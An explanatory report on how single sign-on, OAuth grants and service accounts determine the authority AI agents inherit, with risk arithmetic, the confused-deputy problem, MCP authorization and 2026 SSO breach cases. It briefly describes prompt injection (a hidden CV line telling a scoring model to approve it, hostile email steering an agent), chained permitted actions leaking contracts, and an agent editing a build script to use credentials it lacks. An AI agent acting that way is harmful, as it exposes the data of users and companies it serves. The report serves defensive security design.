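# How Single Sign-On, OAuth Delegation and Service Accounts Concentrate the Authority That AI Agents Inherit

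## How sign-on, delegated access and service accounts work, and how agents get credentials

Identity and access management is the part of computer security that controls who may use which systems, and for what. Most organizations now run it through a few shared services. An employee logs in once at a central service, which gives her access to mail, file storage, payroll and many other applications. Outside applications act on her accounts using tokens, which are strings of characters that grant access. Programs that run without a person present have their own accounts. These arrangements predate AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools with little step-by-step direction. An agent still needs a credential to read mail or update a customer record, and organizations mostly give it a kind they already use.

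Suppose a company gives a sales manager an AI agent connected to her mail, the company's files and its customer database. Before a renewal meeting, she asks it for a one-page brief, which requires one mail thread, one contract and one customer record. The agent's credential determines how much more it could open, and that credential usually starts from her own login.

### One login, many applications

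She opens the customer database in her browser. The database has no password on file for her, so it redirects the browser to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who someone is and confirms it to other applications. She enters her password there and approves a prompt on her phone, which is the second factor. The identity provider then issues a signed statement, or assertion, that names her, the identity provider and the one application that should accept it. The database checks the signature, checks that it is the application named in the assertion, and starts a session. A cookie in her browser then marks her as logged in.

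When she opens the file store an hour later, the browser goes through the identity provider again, but she already has a session there and doesn't have to log in. This is called single sign-on (SSO). It relies on federation, in which one system accepts another's signed statement, or assertion, about a user. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, a guideline from the US standards agency, requires the signature to cover the whole assertion, including its audience and period of validity. Under the guideline, companies are expected to keep an allowlist of the applications that receive employees' details, rather than leave that decision to each employee.

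Most single sign-on uses one of two standards. The older, Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), uses a signed XML document that usually travels through the user's browser. OpenID Connect is a login layer on top of OAuth, the permission standard described below, and its signed statement is a compact token called the ID token.

Sessions spare people from logging in again at every step. NIST's *Session Management* says this matters most in federation, where each login involves several parties across a network. The drawback is that the application's session has its own lifetime. According to Microsoft's summary of token types, the application sets how long its cookie lasts, and whether anyone can cancel the cookie early also depends on the application.

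The signed statement, or assertion, can also be stolen. NIST describes a "bearer" assertion as one that needs no proof beyond its own validity, so an attacker who captures one and successfully presents it can impersonate the user at that application. Safeguards such as sending the assertion directly between the two servers reduce that risk.

### From consent screen to refresh token

Her login identifies her to the database, but it doesn't give the assistant any access. To grant that access, the company needs OAuth, the standard that lets a user or administrator authorize an application to act on an account without sharing the password.

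*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how people used to give outside applications access to their accounts by sharing their passwords. The application stored the password, often in readable form, and could do anything the user could until the user changed it. Changing it also cut off every other application that used it. OAuth replaces the password with a separate, limited credential.

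The standard has four roles. The sales manager is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, the mail service is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the tokens. In a company the identity provider often does that last job. The grant then goes like this:

1. She clicks "connect mail" in the assistant, which sends her browser to the authorization server with a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
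2. The authorization server checks who she is, using her existing session or a fresh login, and shows a consent screen listing the permissions and the assistant's publisher.
3. She accepts. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant trades the code, directly with the authorization server, for an access token and usually a refresh token.
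5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request for mail. The mail service validates it and returns the messages.

Her password never reaches the assistant. The access token grants specific permissions for a limited time, which on Microsoft's platform is between 60 and 90 minutes. The refresh token lasts much longer. The assistant sends it only to the authorization server, not to the mail service, and the authorization server returns a new access token with the same permissions or fewer.

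Microsoft's refresh tokens last 24 hours by default for applications that run entirely in a browser page and 90 days for all others. Each use produces a new refresh token, so an assistant that prepares a brief every Monday can keep its access indefinitely. Microsoft ties each refresh token to a user and an application, not to a particular service, so an application can use the same one to get access tokens for both mail and files if the user has approved both.

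The grant is designed to outlast the login, so the assistant can keep sorting a user's inbox after she logs out. The grant can also remain valid after events that she would expect to end it. Microsoft publishes a list of how different events affect refresh tokens. If an application runs on a server and keeps its own secret, as most hosted assistants do, its token stays valid when the user's password expires, when she changes or resets it herself, and when she signs out everywhere through single sign-out. The token stops working if she or an administrator explicitly revokes her tokens, or if an administrator resets her password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center. An administrator's reset in the Azure portal leaves the token valid.

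Other providers handle password changes differently. Under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a password change revokes the tokens of any application with permission to read the user's mail, and the application stops syncing until the user logs in and grants access again. OAuth leaves each provider to decide whether a grant survives a password change.

Revocation also has a delay. Canceling the refresh token stops the application from getting new access tokens, but its current one normally works until it expires. Microsoft warns administrators of a possible delay before a revocation takes effect. An application can remove most of the delay by supporting continuous access evaluation, which lets it learn of a cancellation before the token expires.

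None of this later traffic involves a second factor. The user answers the phone prompt at login, and the login and consent produce the token. When the assistant requests mail at three in the morning, there is no user to prompt, so the mail service checks whether the token is genuine, in date and valid for the request. The identity provider can refuse the next refresh and require a new login, but until it does, the token is enough. Usually, anyone who holds the token can use it. Google Cloud, for example, describes its access tokens as bearer tokens and does not tie their use to a particular application, so a second program or a thief can use a copy exactly as the first program did.

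Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to OAuth, told Security Point Break's *The OAuth Access was Approved. But the AI Agent Chaos was Not* that these grants last because developers did not want to pester users. They decided "we're going to ask them once" and remember the answer. As a result, users have many connections that they approved at some point and rarely look at again.

### User consent and administrator consent

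The sales manager can consent only for herself. Microsoft calls what she grants a delegated permission. Under it, the assistant can access a resource only if it has the required scope and she can access the resource herself. In Microsoft's example, when a user grants an application the Files.Read.All permission, the application can read only the files that user can open, despite the "All" in the name.

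Files.Read.All also exists as an application permission, for software that runs with no user signed in. In that form it covers every file in the organization, and generally only an administrator can grant it. The two forms differ by one word on a settings page, so someone who reads only the permission's name cannot tell whether an assistant has access to one employee's files or everyone's.

Administrators can also approve delegated permissions for the whole workforce. Employees then see no consent screen for the application, so none of them individually chooses to connect it. Each person's own access still limits what the assistant can do in her name. Microsoft calls organization-wide consent a sensitive operation and advises administrators not to grant it unless they understand who controls the application and why it requests the permissions. Administrators can grant powers this way that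 include full access to all mailboxes and full impersonation of users.

Companies can restrict what employees approve on their own. Microsoft's built-in settings can block user consent entirely, allow it only for low-impact permissions requested by applications from verified publishers or the company itself, or allow it for anything that does not require an administrator. An employee who may not consent can send a request with a written justification to a reviewer, who approves or denies it. The company decides how closely the reviewer examines the scopes.

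### Accounts that belong to software

Many programs have no user whose access they can borrow. A nightly backup or a billing job, for example, needs access when nobody is logged in, so organizations give it a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person.

Application registrations and API keys are related to service accounts. An application registration is the identity provider's record of a piece of software: its identifier, the secret or certificate it logs in with, and the permissions it may request. Through OAuth's client credentials grant, the application presents its own secret and receives an access token, with no consent screen and no person involved. An API key is a cruder credential, a long string that a service issues to a caller and then accepts without further proof of identity, often with no expiry date.

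These credentials accumulate, and Google Cloud's guidance for its customers explains why. Companies manage employees' accounts through joiner-mover-leaver processes, which grant access when someone is hired, change it when they move to another department, and remove it when they resign. Service accounts aren't tied to anyone's employment, so no resignation triggers a review, and the engineer who created the account may have left long ago.

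Service accounts are harder to manage when applications share them. If three applications use one account and the company retires one application, it may be unclear whether the account is still needed. As the other two change, the account accumulates the permissions each requires. Google Cloud's audit logs record the service account's name but not the application that used it, so they may not show which application did what. Deleting an account to see what breaks is risky because a new account with the same name does not regain the old one's permissions. Google Cloud recommends disabling unused accounts and waiting before deleting them.

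Some service accounts start with more access than they need. Certain Google Cloud services create a default service account and, depending on the organization's settings, give it a role that can read and modify all resources in its project. Google Cloud describes this role as a convenience that the services do not need. Domain-wide delegation lets a service account act as any user in a company's Google Workspace, including top administrators. Scopes can limit which types of data the account can reach, but not which users' data.

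Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* lists email inboxes, file shares and backup storage among the places where key files end up. An AI office assistant reads those same places, so its reach includes any further credentials it could find there.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

For authorization, an agent is an ordinary client application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, starts from the premise that an agent's requests to outside systems resemble those of any other software, whatever goes on inside the agent. A company setting up the sales manager's assistant has roughly three options.

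The company can let the assistant use the manager's token. She connects mail, files and the customer database herself, through the consent flow above. Microsoft's double limit applies, so the assistant cannot open a file that she cannot. Within the scopes she approved, though, it can open everything she can, which for a manager with six years of mail is far more than one thread. The assistant is impersonating her, and South reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own action, so someone investigating a deleted file sees only her name. The company may not know about the connection. If the customer database runs its own authorization server, the grant is stored there, and Parecki says that the identity provider and the company's administrators cannot see it unless the database exposes it.

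The company can instead run the assistant under a shared service account. An administrator sets it up once, employees don't have to go through consent screens, and the assistant can work overnight. But the account has to cover every employee the assistant serves, so it needs access to all their mailboxes or all the company's files. An employee's own permissions no longer limit what the assistant can access for them. If a colleague should not see a certain contract, the assistant's own software has to withhold it, because the file store would release it. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output, and a single broad account makes that hard. The logs also show only the service account, not the employee who made the request.

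The remaining option is to give the assistant its own identity, with an entry in the company directory, a named owner, its own permissions and a date for review or removal. Microsoft and Okta, another large identity provider, sell products for this. South thinks the most likely near-term version is an enhanced service account whose token also carries the agent's model, provider and version. That would solve the problem of the missing owner and part of the logging problem, but it would not reduce the agent's permissions, which could still cover every mailbox. More ambitious designs use a token that names both the user and the agent, which is delegation in the strict sense.

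Nobody has measured well how common each option is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures in which 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, 45.6% use shared API keys, and the rest rely on credentials inherited from people. These figures are second-hand and count organizations rather than agents, and one company can easily use all three methods. They do suggest that giving agents their own identities was still a minority practice.

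Researchers disagree about how well existing systems suit agents. Otsuka and colleagues write that identity systems built for humans have "collapsed" under agents, and that OAuth and SAML cannot govern agents that start sub-agents without human involvement. South, by contrast, considers existing OAuth a well-understood and robust solution for a single assistant that queries a company's own customer database and internal documents through the company's identity provider. South sees problems when work crosses company boundaries, continues long after the user has left, or passes from one agent to another. By that standard, the sales manager's assistant is an easy case. But this assessment assumes that administrators have limited the assistant's permissions to what its work requires, which OAuth itself cannot ensure.

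### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which used to require a custom integration for each system. A program called an MCP server sits in front of a service, such as email, and gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions, like "search messages" or "send message". The MCP client, on the agent's side, reads the list, and the model picks which tool to call. Abhishek Agrawal, who runs the security company Material Security, told Security Point Break that "MCP is just a vocabulary" and that the OAuth connection determines what the agent may do.

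The first version of MCP had no authentication, according to South. In its current revision, dated July 28, 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should follow OAuth 2.1, which consolidates accepted practice. Much of that practice appears in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, which also deprecates OAuth's less secure modes. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client should not use this flow. They take credentials "from the environment", which in practice means whatever key or token someone has stored in that machine's settings.

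For remote servers, the MCP specification requires the client to name the server for which it wants a token. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass them along, so a token for the mail server does not work on the customer database's server. These rules protect only the connection between the client and the MCP server. The MCP server then has to log in to the actual mail service or database, and South notes that MCP has not fully standardized this second step, which often relies on custom code. Even if the sales manager's token is narrow and issued for the correct server, that server can reach the database through one broad service account, and she would have no way to tell.

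Under the MCP specification, clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers should state which scopes an operation requires. If the server gives no such guidance, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. If the server later refuses an operation, the client can request more access. The new request should combine the scopes it requested before with the missing ones, so the set grows over a long task. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, defends this approach as suited to agents, whose tasks run for a long time and reveal new needs, and expects refresh tokens to matter more for the same reason. Tabata stresses that neither mechanism is new. MCP clients must not assume they will get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one.

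Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that has been stable since 2026, routes the assistant's access through the identity provider again and lets administrators approve MCP servers once for the whole organization. When the sales manager logs in, the assistant's client obtains a signed grant from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at each approved server, with no consent screens. That single login connects the assistant to mail, files and the customer database before she has asked it to do anything. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic has built it into its Claude products. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how users inherit access through the groups and roles they already have. Administrators gain one place to set policy and one audit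 trail, both of which individual grants lacked.

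## What the protocols imply about how far one credential reaches

The sales manager's assistant needs three items for its brief, but its credential gives it access to three entire systems, some of which hold credentials to other systems. A company can estimate on paper how far this access extends, based on how sign-on, tokens and service accounts work. The estimate covers what a credential could open, not how often anyone has misused one.

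### Counting what a credential opens

A credential's reach consists of the systems it opens directly, the systems opened by usable credentials stored in those, and so on until no new systems are added. This process always ends because a company has a finite number of systems, and mathematicians call the resulting set a closure. More exactly, let D(c) be the systems that credential c opens directly, and K(s) the usable credentials stored in system s. The reach R(c) is the smallest set that contains D(c) and, for every system s in R(c) and every credential k in K(s), also contains D(k).

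The idea predates AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) described "identity snowball" attacks, in which someone who controls one computer uses the privileges of the people logged in there to attack other computers. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents and their permissions, reports a similar definition of "blast radius" as all the resources a subject can access in a graph of permissions.

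Take an invented company with nine systems, where the assistant's token opens three of them.

| Round | Credential | Where it is stored | Systems it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The assistant's token | With the assistant | Mail, files, customer database | 3 |
| 1 | Service account key | An old mail attachment | Backup storage, data warehouse | 5 |
| 1 | API key | A spreadsheet in the file store | Billing | 6 |
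| 2 | Deployment secret | Backup storage | Source code, production database | 8 |
| 3 | Copy of the API key | Source code | None | 8 |

Payroll, the ninth system, stays out of reach. Its password is in an old email, but payroll also requires a prompt on the manager's phone, which none of the other eight systems can supply. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) represents this case in a diagram called an account access graph. Multi-factor login is an "and" node, which opens only when every input is present. Where a user can choose between two ways in, the graph has an "or" node, and the weaker way determines how secure the account is.

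The count also helps the company decide what to fix first. Taking the customer database out of the token's scopes puts one of the eight systems out of reach. Deleting the key from the old attachment puts four out of reach, because backup storage, the warehouse, the source code and the production database can be reached only through that key. The consent screen lists the scopes but not the attachment.

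Reach is an upper limit on what the assistant will actually use, since it may never open that attachment. A count of reachable systems also gives the lunch menu the same weight as the production database. Reach can also change over time. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves that two sets of grants can give the same access today and different access after someone revokes a grant. Suppose the assistant can read the manager's files in one company only because she consented, while in a second company she consented and an administrator also approved the assistant for the whole workforce. The assistant can read the same files in both, but if she withdraws her consent, it loses access only in the first. A security team therefore needs to know the individual grants to predict what a revocation will achieve, because a list of what each credential opens doesn't include them.

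The graph can also grow while an agent works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent with permission to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order, price, payment and delivery all pass their checks, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential that greatly extends the agent's reach. A refund would return the money without canceling the credential. Computing a closure is easy when the graph is fixed. Once actions can create new permissions, the general question of whether someone could ever acquire a given right is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by restricting their system to types of resources whose effects it can compute in advance.

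*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a more reassuring theorem. If every agent in a chain passes on a narrower scope than it received, and inherits the risk budget that earlier agents have already used, then each agent can reach only resources that the one before it could reach. An attacker who takes over the third agent can do at most what that agent could do. This is attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but not grow as it is passed on. The guarantee covers only authority that agents pass down the chain. It doesn't cover the service account key in the old attachment, because nobody delegated it. A sub-agent that can read the mailbox can pick up the key, however narrow its scope is.

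### Forty accounts or one

Reach measures how much damage a compromise could do, but not how likely one is. Supporters of single sign-on usually argue that it makes a compromise less likely, while critics usually argue that it makes one more damaging. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two trade off.

An employee uses forty applications, each with a separate account. If each account has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, an average of 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 accounts are compromised per year, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Her company then moves all forty behind one sign-on account, with a second factor and better monitoring, and the yearly chance of compromise is 0.5%. The average falls to 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 accounts per year, but each compromise now gives access to all forty applications.

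If she adds an AI agent whose vendor stores tokens for ten of her applications, and there is a 2% chance per year that someone steals them, the average number of applications exposed per year rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. That doubles the average, although the vendor can open only a quarter of her applications. Her strong login does not reduce this added risk, because a stolen bearer token works without the phone prompt.

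| Invented arrangement | Average accounts lost per year | Chance of any loss | Accounts lost in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty separate accounts | 0.8 | 55% | 1 |
| One sign-on account | 0.2 | 0.5% | 40 |
| One sign-on account and an agent vendor | 0.4 | 2.5% | 40 or 10 |
| Four sign-on accounts, ten applications each | 0.2 | 2% | 10 |

Judged by averages, the case for centralizing is strong. Single sign-on is better whenever the central account is less likely to be compromised than a typical separate one. The number of applications, forty here, doesn't matter because it cancels out of the comparison. The central account's chance of compromise would have to quadruple, from 0.5% to 2%, before the advantage disappeared.

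One objection is that the average number of accounts lost is the wrong measure. Someone who holds a person's mail, contracts and payment approvals together can do more damage than three thieves who each hold one. Suppose the company scores a year's harm as the square of the number of accounts lost. The forty separate accounts then average about 1.4 and the single sign-on account averages 8, which reverses the ranking. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about centralization because they add up harm differently.

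The last row of the table is a compromise. Splitting the applications among four sign-on accounts leaves the average at 0.2 and limits a single loss to ten applications, but makes losses more frequent. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, treat the same trade-off in a general form. They divide services into trust domains, each with its own issuer of credentials. For each point that could be compromised, they multiply the probability of compromise by the total weight of the services the point reaches, then add up the results. They show that this sum never understates the expected loss, whether or not the compromises are independent. The sum can slightly overstate the loss. In the example, 0.4 counts ten applications twice in any year when both the sign-on account and the vendor fail. If the failures are independent, the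 exact figure is 0.399.

Taipale and Lainio also tried their method on the recorded traffic of a software system with 32 services. Splitting the system into up to six domains, within a limit on added delay, lowered the expected impact by as much as 36% compared with a single domain. They invented the risk figures and set the risk of a compromised issuer to zero, so the improvement came from how services passed credentials to one another inside each domain. The result is weak evidence of how much a company gains by splitting up its identity provider. They also show that a compromised issuer can reach services across a boundary if those services accept its credentials. Federation has services accept credentials this way, so two departments with separate login systems may share more risk than their network diagram shows.

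The forty-account model rests on several assumptions that often fail. It treats separate accounts as independent, but people reuse passwords. If the employee uses one password for all forty applications, the average loss is still 0.8, but each theft exposes all forty, which is the same worst case as single sign-on and four times as likely. Separate accounts can also lack a second factor, as in the 2024 thefts from customers of the data platform Snowflake.

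Email also concentrates authority, because many applications send password resets there. If twenty of her other accounts can be reset through her mailbox, the average loss with separate accounts rises from 0.8 to about 1.2. Part of the concentration that critics attribute to single sign-on therefore existed before it.

The model also assumes a fixed probability of compromise. A login that opens forty applications is worth more effort to an attacker than one that opens only one, so 0.5% may be too low. Taipale and Lainio also take compromise probabilities as given, and they acknowledge that dividing a system may change the real exposure. The calculations cover only one employee. A compromise of the identity provider would affect everyone's forty applications, while a theft from the agent vendor could affect every customer whose tokens it stores.

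The arithmetic covers only credentials that someone steals or takes over, so it omits the damage an agent's credential can do without leaving the agent.

### The confused deputy

The standard account of such damage is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

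The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and every permission check gave the correct answer. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. Refusing all files in other directories wouldn't work because users had good reasons to put output there, and refusing the billing file by name would have required a list of every other sensitive file. As the staff added exceptions, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators.

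*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the problem to ambient authority, defined as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone worthy. A person there can't choose to enter a room only on behalf of whoever sent her. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but, having none for the billing file, could not ask the compiler to write to it.

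An AI agent that reads mail is in the compiler's position. It acts with the authority of the sales manager's tokens, but an outsider who writes to her can supply text that names a file or a recipient. OAuth tokens are not strictly ambient, since the assistant's software attaches a particular token to each request. But the language model inside the assistant usually just chooses a tool and fills in a file name, and the software around it adds whatever credential makes the call work. Even a carefully chosen token doesn't limit the authority to the named file, because one token covers every file she can open. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives a more direct example of ambient authority, in which an agent runs in an environment that contains cloud credentials, and any command it runs while reading an untrusted code repository can use them.

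The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's 1988 compiler, which could tell the user's file name from its own instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In his example of prompt injection, a recruiting tool uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that a complete fix of that kind will ever exist for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable".

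For the same reason, capabilities would help less here than they would have helped Tymshare. A programmer can write a compiler that always uses one key for statistics and another for the user's output, but a model with two clearly labeled keys might still pick the wrong one because of an instruction in an email. Miller and colleagues warned that removing ambient authority allows a program to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that it will. Capabilities would still limit the damage, since the model could misuse only the keys it has.

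David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a customer's email would then have no access, because the customer has none. This simple rule would stop the attack, but it would also block the sales manager's brief, which combines a customer's email with an internal contract. To allow the brief, the designers would have to divide the work so that the part that reads the email can't direct the part that opens the contract.

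### Permitted actions that add up to something else

Hardy's compiler did its damage in a single write, but an agent can do damage through several steps that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose the assistant may read contracts, because briefs require them, and may send mail, because the manager wants help with replies. If it reads a contract and mails the text to a competitor, it has used each permission once and within its scope. The file store handles only the authorized read and the mail service only the authorized message, so neither has grounds to refuse.

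*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and says that one property setting attacks on agents apart is that the harm comes from the combination of authorized actions, not from any one of them. The survey excluded position papers and much of the material practitioners publish outside journals, so it shows what researchers study and not how often such attacks happen.

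The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. If the agent can read from and write to ten applications, an administrator has twenty permissions to review, but these create 10 × 9 = 90 routes by which information can move from one application to another. A consent screen lists the permissions, not the routes. Most of the routes are harmless, and some are the reason for having an agent.

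Zhu and Wang describe the rule a company would want here, under which an agent may hold permission to read sensitive data or permission to publish externally, but not both. Checking permissions one at a time cannot enforce this rule, because each permission is approved and only the combination is forbidden. An ordinary OAuth deployment has no obvious place to check all of an agent's permissions together when the file store and the mail service have different authorization servers. A shared identity provider could inspect both grants, but not the individual reads and messages.

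Automated build systems, which test and release software, can extend an agent's authority further. Goel describes an agent that runs in a restricted environment but may start a build process that has production credentials the agent lacks. If the agent can also edit the process's script, it controls those credentials in practice without holding them. The closure from earlier would miss this if it followed only stored credentials. A fuller count has to include every system that will act on the agent's instructions.

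### Four assumptions that agents break

The confused deputy problem could arise under almost any login system, but other problems come from the circumstances OAuth and SAML were designed for. Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth assumes a person who consents in real time and a single step of delegation, and that SAML assumes a limited browser session. A fourth assumption, that an application behaves predictably, appears in South's comparison of agents with ordinary software. Some of these assumptions hold up better than others.

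OAuth already supports software that runs when nobody is there to consent, whether a backup program or an agent, through refresh tokens and a separate grant for software without a user. But its basic flow has no way to ask the absent manager about one unexpected action. A later standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, does this by sending a request to her phone while the agent waits or does other work. South considers it well suited to agents, but Otsuka and colleagues reply that it can't keep up with the pace at which agents act. Both can be right, since the method suits an occasional large payment but would be useless for a thousand file reads. South, too, expects people who face thousands of requests to approve them by reflex.

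The assumption of a single hop is harder to fix. Ordinarily, the manager authorizes one assistant, which calls one service. If the assistant gives part of the work to a research agent, which in turn calls a translation agent, the last service should be able to verify that the manager authorized the whole chain and that no agent widened the permissions. An existing extension, token exchange, can produce a token that names both the user and the agent acting for her. But according to Otsuka and colleagues, no widely deployed format lets a service verify a longer chain. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for scopes, so a service often can't tell whether "edit records" at one company is narrower than "manage accounts" at another.

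SAML relies on a browser session, so it is a poor match for software that has no browser, and Otsuka and colleagues give it a failing grade for agents. The practical effect seems smaller than the grade suggests, because a company can use SAML to log in the employee and OAuth to authorize her assistant, as many applications already do. It matters more that the OAuth grant remains valid after the login session ends.

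The assumption with the largest consequences is that software behaves predictably. A calendar application with permission to read all of a user's mail might use it only to find meeting invitations, because its code does nothing else. Companies have relied on such narrow programs to limit how broad permissions are used. An agent with the same permission can use any part of it, depending on what someone asks and what it reads. South adds that a button click clearly records what the user wanted, whereas an agent has to infer the limits of its task from a sentence, a forwarded thread or a scanned invoice. Authentication doesn't help, because it establishes only which software is calling, not what that software will do.

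### Configuration or protocol?

A security engineer might answer that none of this shows a fault in OAuth, because the standard lets a company grant narrow permissions and the company granted broad ones. Goel takes roughly this position, attributing many of the risks to tools with too much privilege rather than to a new kind of vulnerability. South's view that OAuth works well for agents inside one company is consistent with this position.

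Goel's conclusion follows partly from its premises. The threat model assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and that the risk comes from excess privilege, so the analysis could hardly have found fault with the design. Goel also concedes that the authority is hard to restrict without preventing the agent from doing its job, which is awkward for an explanation that blames only configuration.

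Otsuka and colleagues disagree, calling the gaps structural and writing that more engineering effort alone won't close them. That claim is too strong. They say that unmodified OAuth forces a company either to let the agent impersonate the user or to issue broad static keys, but they then describe the token exchange that avoids both. The lack of a format for long delegation chains is a serious gap, but standards bodies have filled gaps like it before. They also object that an agent, once connected to an MCP server, can use every tool on it without a separate check. But under MCP's July 2026 revision, servers are supposed to state which scopes an operation requires, so a developer who does the work can separate permission to read from permission to send.

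We can test the two positions on the invented company. Suppose an administrator removes every stray key from mail, files and backups, which reduces the assistant's reach from eight systems to three. She then cuts the vendor's tokens from ten applications to the three that briefs require, which lowers the vendor's share of the yearly loss from 0.2 accounts to 0.06. Finally, she removes the permission to send mail or change files. A hostile email may still mislead the assistant into writing a bad brief, but the brief goes only to the manager, who was already entitled to see everything in it.

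The one remaining excess is that the assistant can read six years of mail to find one thread. OAuth has an extension for detailed requests of this kind, but the administrator can use it only if the mail service supports it, so the shortcoming is in the product rather than the protocol. For the brief, then, the reply that this is a configuration problem is mostly correct, and better settings would remove most of the danger.

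It fails when the manager gives the assistant a second job, answering customers' questions about their contracts. The assistant now has to read text from outsiders, open confidential files and send mail to outsiders. The job requires all three, so the administrator can't remove any of them. She could reduce the risk by restricting the recipients or having a person approve each reply. But these controls apply to individual actions, and a token with permission to read files and send mail doesn't include them. The remaining weakness is in the model more than in OAuth. The model can mistake a customer's text for the manager's instructions, and a correctly issued token will then authorize the resulting action.

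## Breaches of sign-on accounts and identity providers

Breach reports describe real companies rather than the invented one used earlier. In each case, someone obtained a credential, and investigators later worked out what it gave access to. Such a report can show that a path existed and the harm to people whose data was exposed, but not how common such paths are. Nobody publishes the number of sign-on accounts that went a year without being compromised. Companies can't report intrusions they never notice, and nobody records the thefts that a central login prevented. Case reports therefore can't supply the yearly chance of compromise used in the comparison between forty accounts and one. They are better evidence of the size of a single loss.

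Most reports on these breaches come from the breached company, which has customers to reassure, or from security firms that sell protection. Government reviews are rarer and usually better, because the reviewers can question the company and publish what it got wrong.

### The phone calls of January 2026

In early and mid-January 2026, callers posing as IT staff phoned employees at several companies and told them to update their login settings. The employees entered their passwords and second-factor codes on fake login pages. The callers then registered their own devices as second factors so they could keep logging in, according to Mandiant, Google's incident-response business (The Hacker News, 2026). Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) notes that these incidents included an already public campaign against Okta customers.

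Each caller gained access to one employee's sign-on account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), a government agency, warned that intruders in this kind of campaign typically use a single sign-on identity to reach email, document stores, customer databases, HR platforms and analytics tools. They then export data through the applications' normal functions, usually without installing malware. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) found no security flaw in the vendors' products that would explain the thefts. The login systems worked as designed, but the employees gave the second factor to the intruders.

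Sources differ on the number of victims. Aviatrix, a security vendor relying on another vendor's research, names Panera Bread, Crunchbase and Betterment as companies that confirmed unauthorized access and data theft. The list is surely incomplete. In *Welcome to BlackFile*, Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) followed one group that used the same methods and estimate that it targeted dozens of organizations in North America, Australia and the UK. That estimate may include organizations the group failed to breach.

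The attackers' own figures are larger. A typical BlackFile ransom note listed terabytes of data, tens of thousands of emails from executives' mailboxes and complete exports of customer records. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and this group had already used the name of a better-known gang, ShinyHunters, to make a threat more credible. But Google's investigators saw the group's script download more than a million files from one victim's SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores. Larsen and colleagues don't report how many accounts that took or how long the access lasted.

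Mandiant advises companies to end an intrusion of this kind by disabling the compromised accounts and revoking every active session and OAuth authorization, both at the identity provider and in the individual applications. It also advises them to temporarily block new device registrations. Changing the password alone could leave the intruder with a working session and a registered phone.

### The second half of 2026

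Attackers continued to phone employees. In September, *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) described intrusions at Microsoft's customers in which attackers again deceived an employee and then reached SharePoint, OneDrive and email. In November, a new group called Inception opened a leak site and named seven US companies as victims. According to *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), none of the companies had confirmed a breach by November 25, so all seven breaches remain the attackers' claims. *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Okta links the group to a cluster associated with ShinyHunters and that the group denies this.

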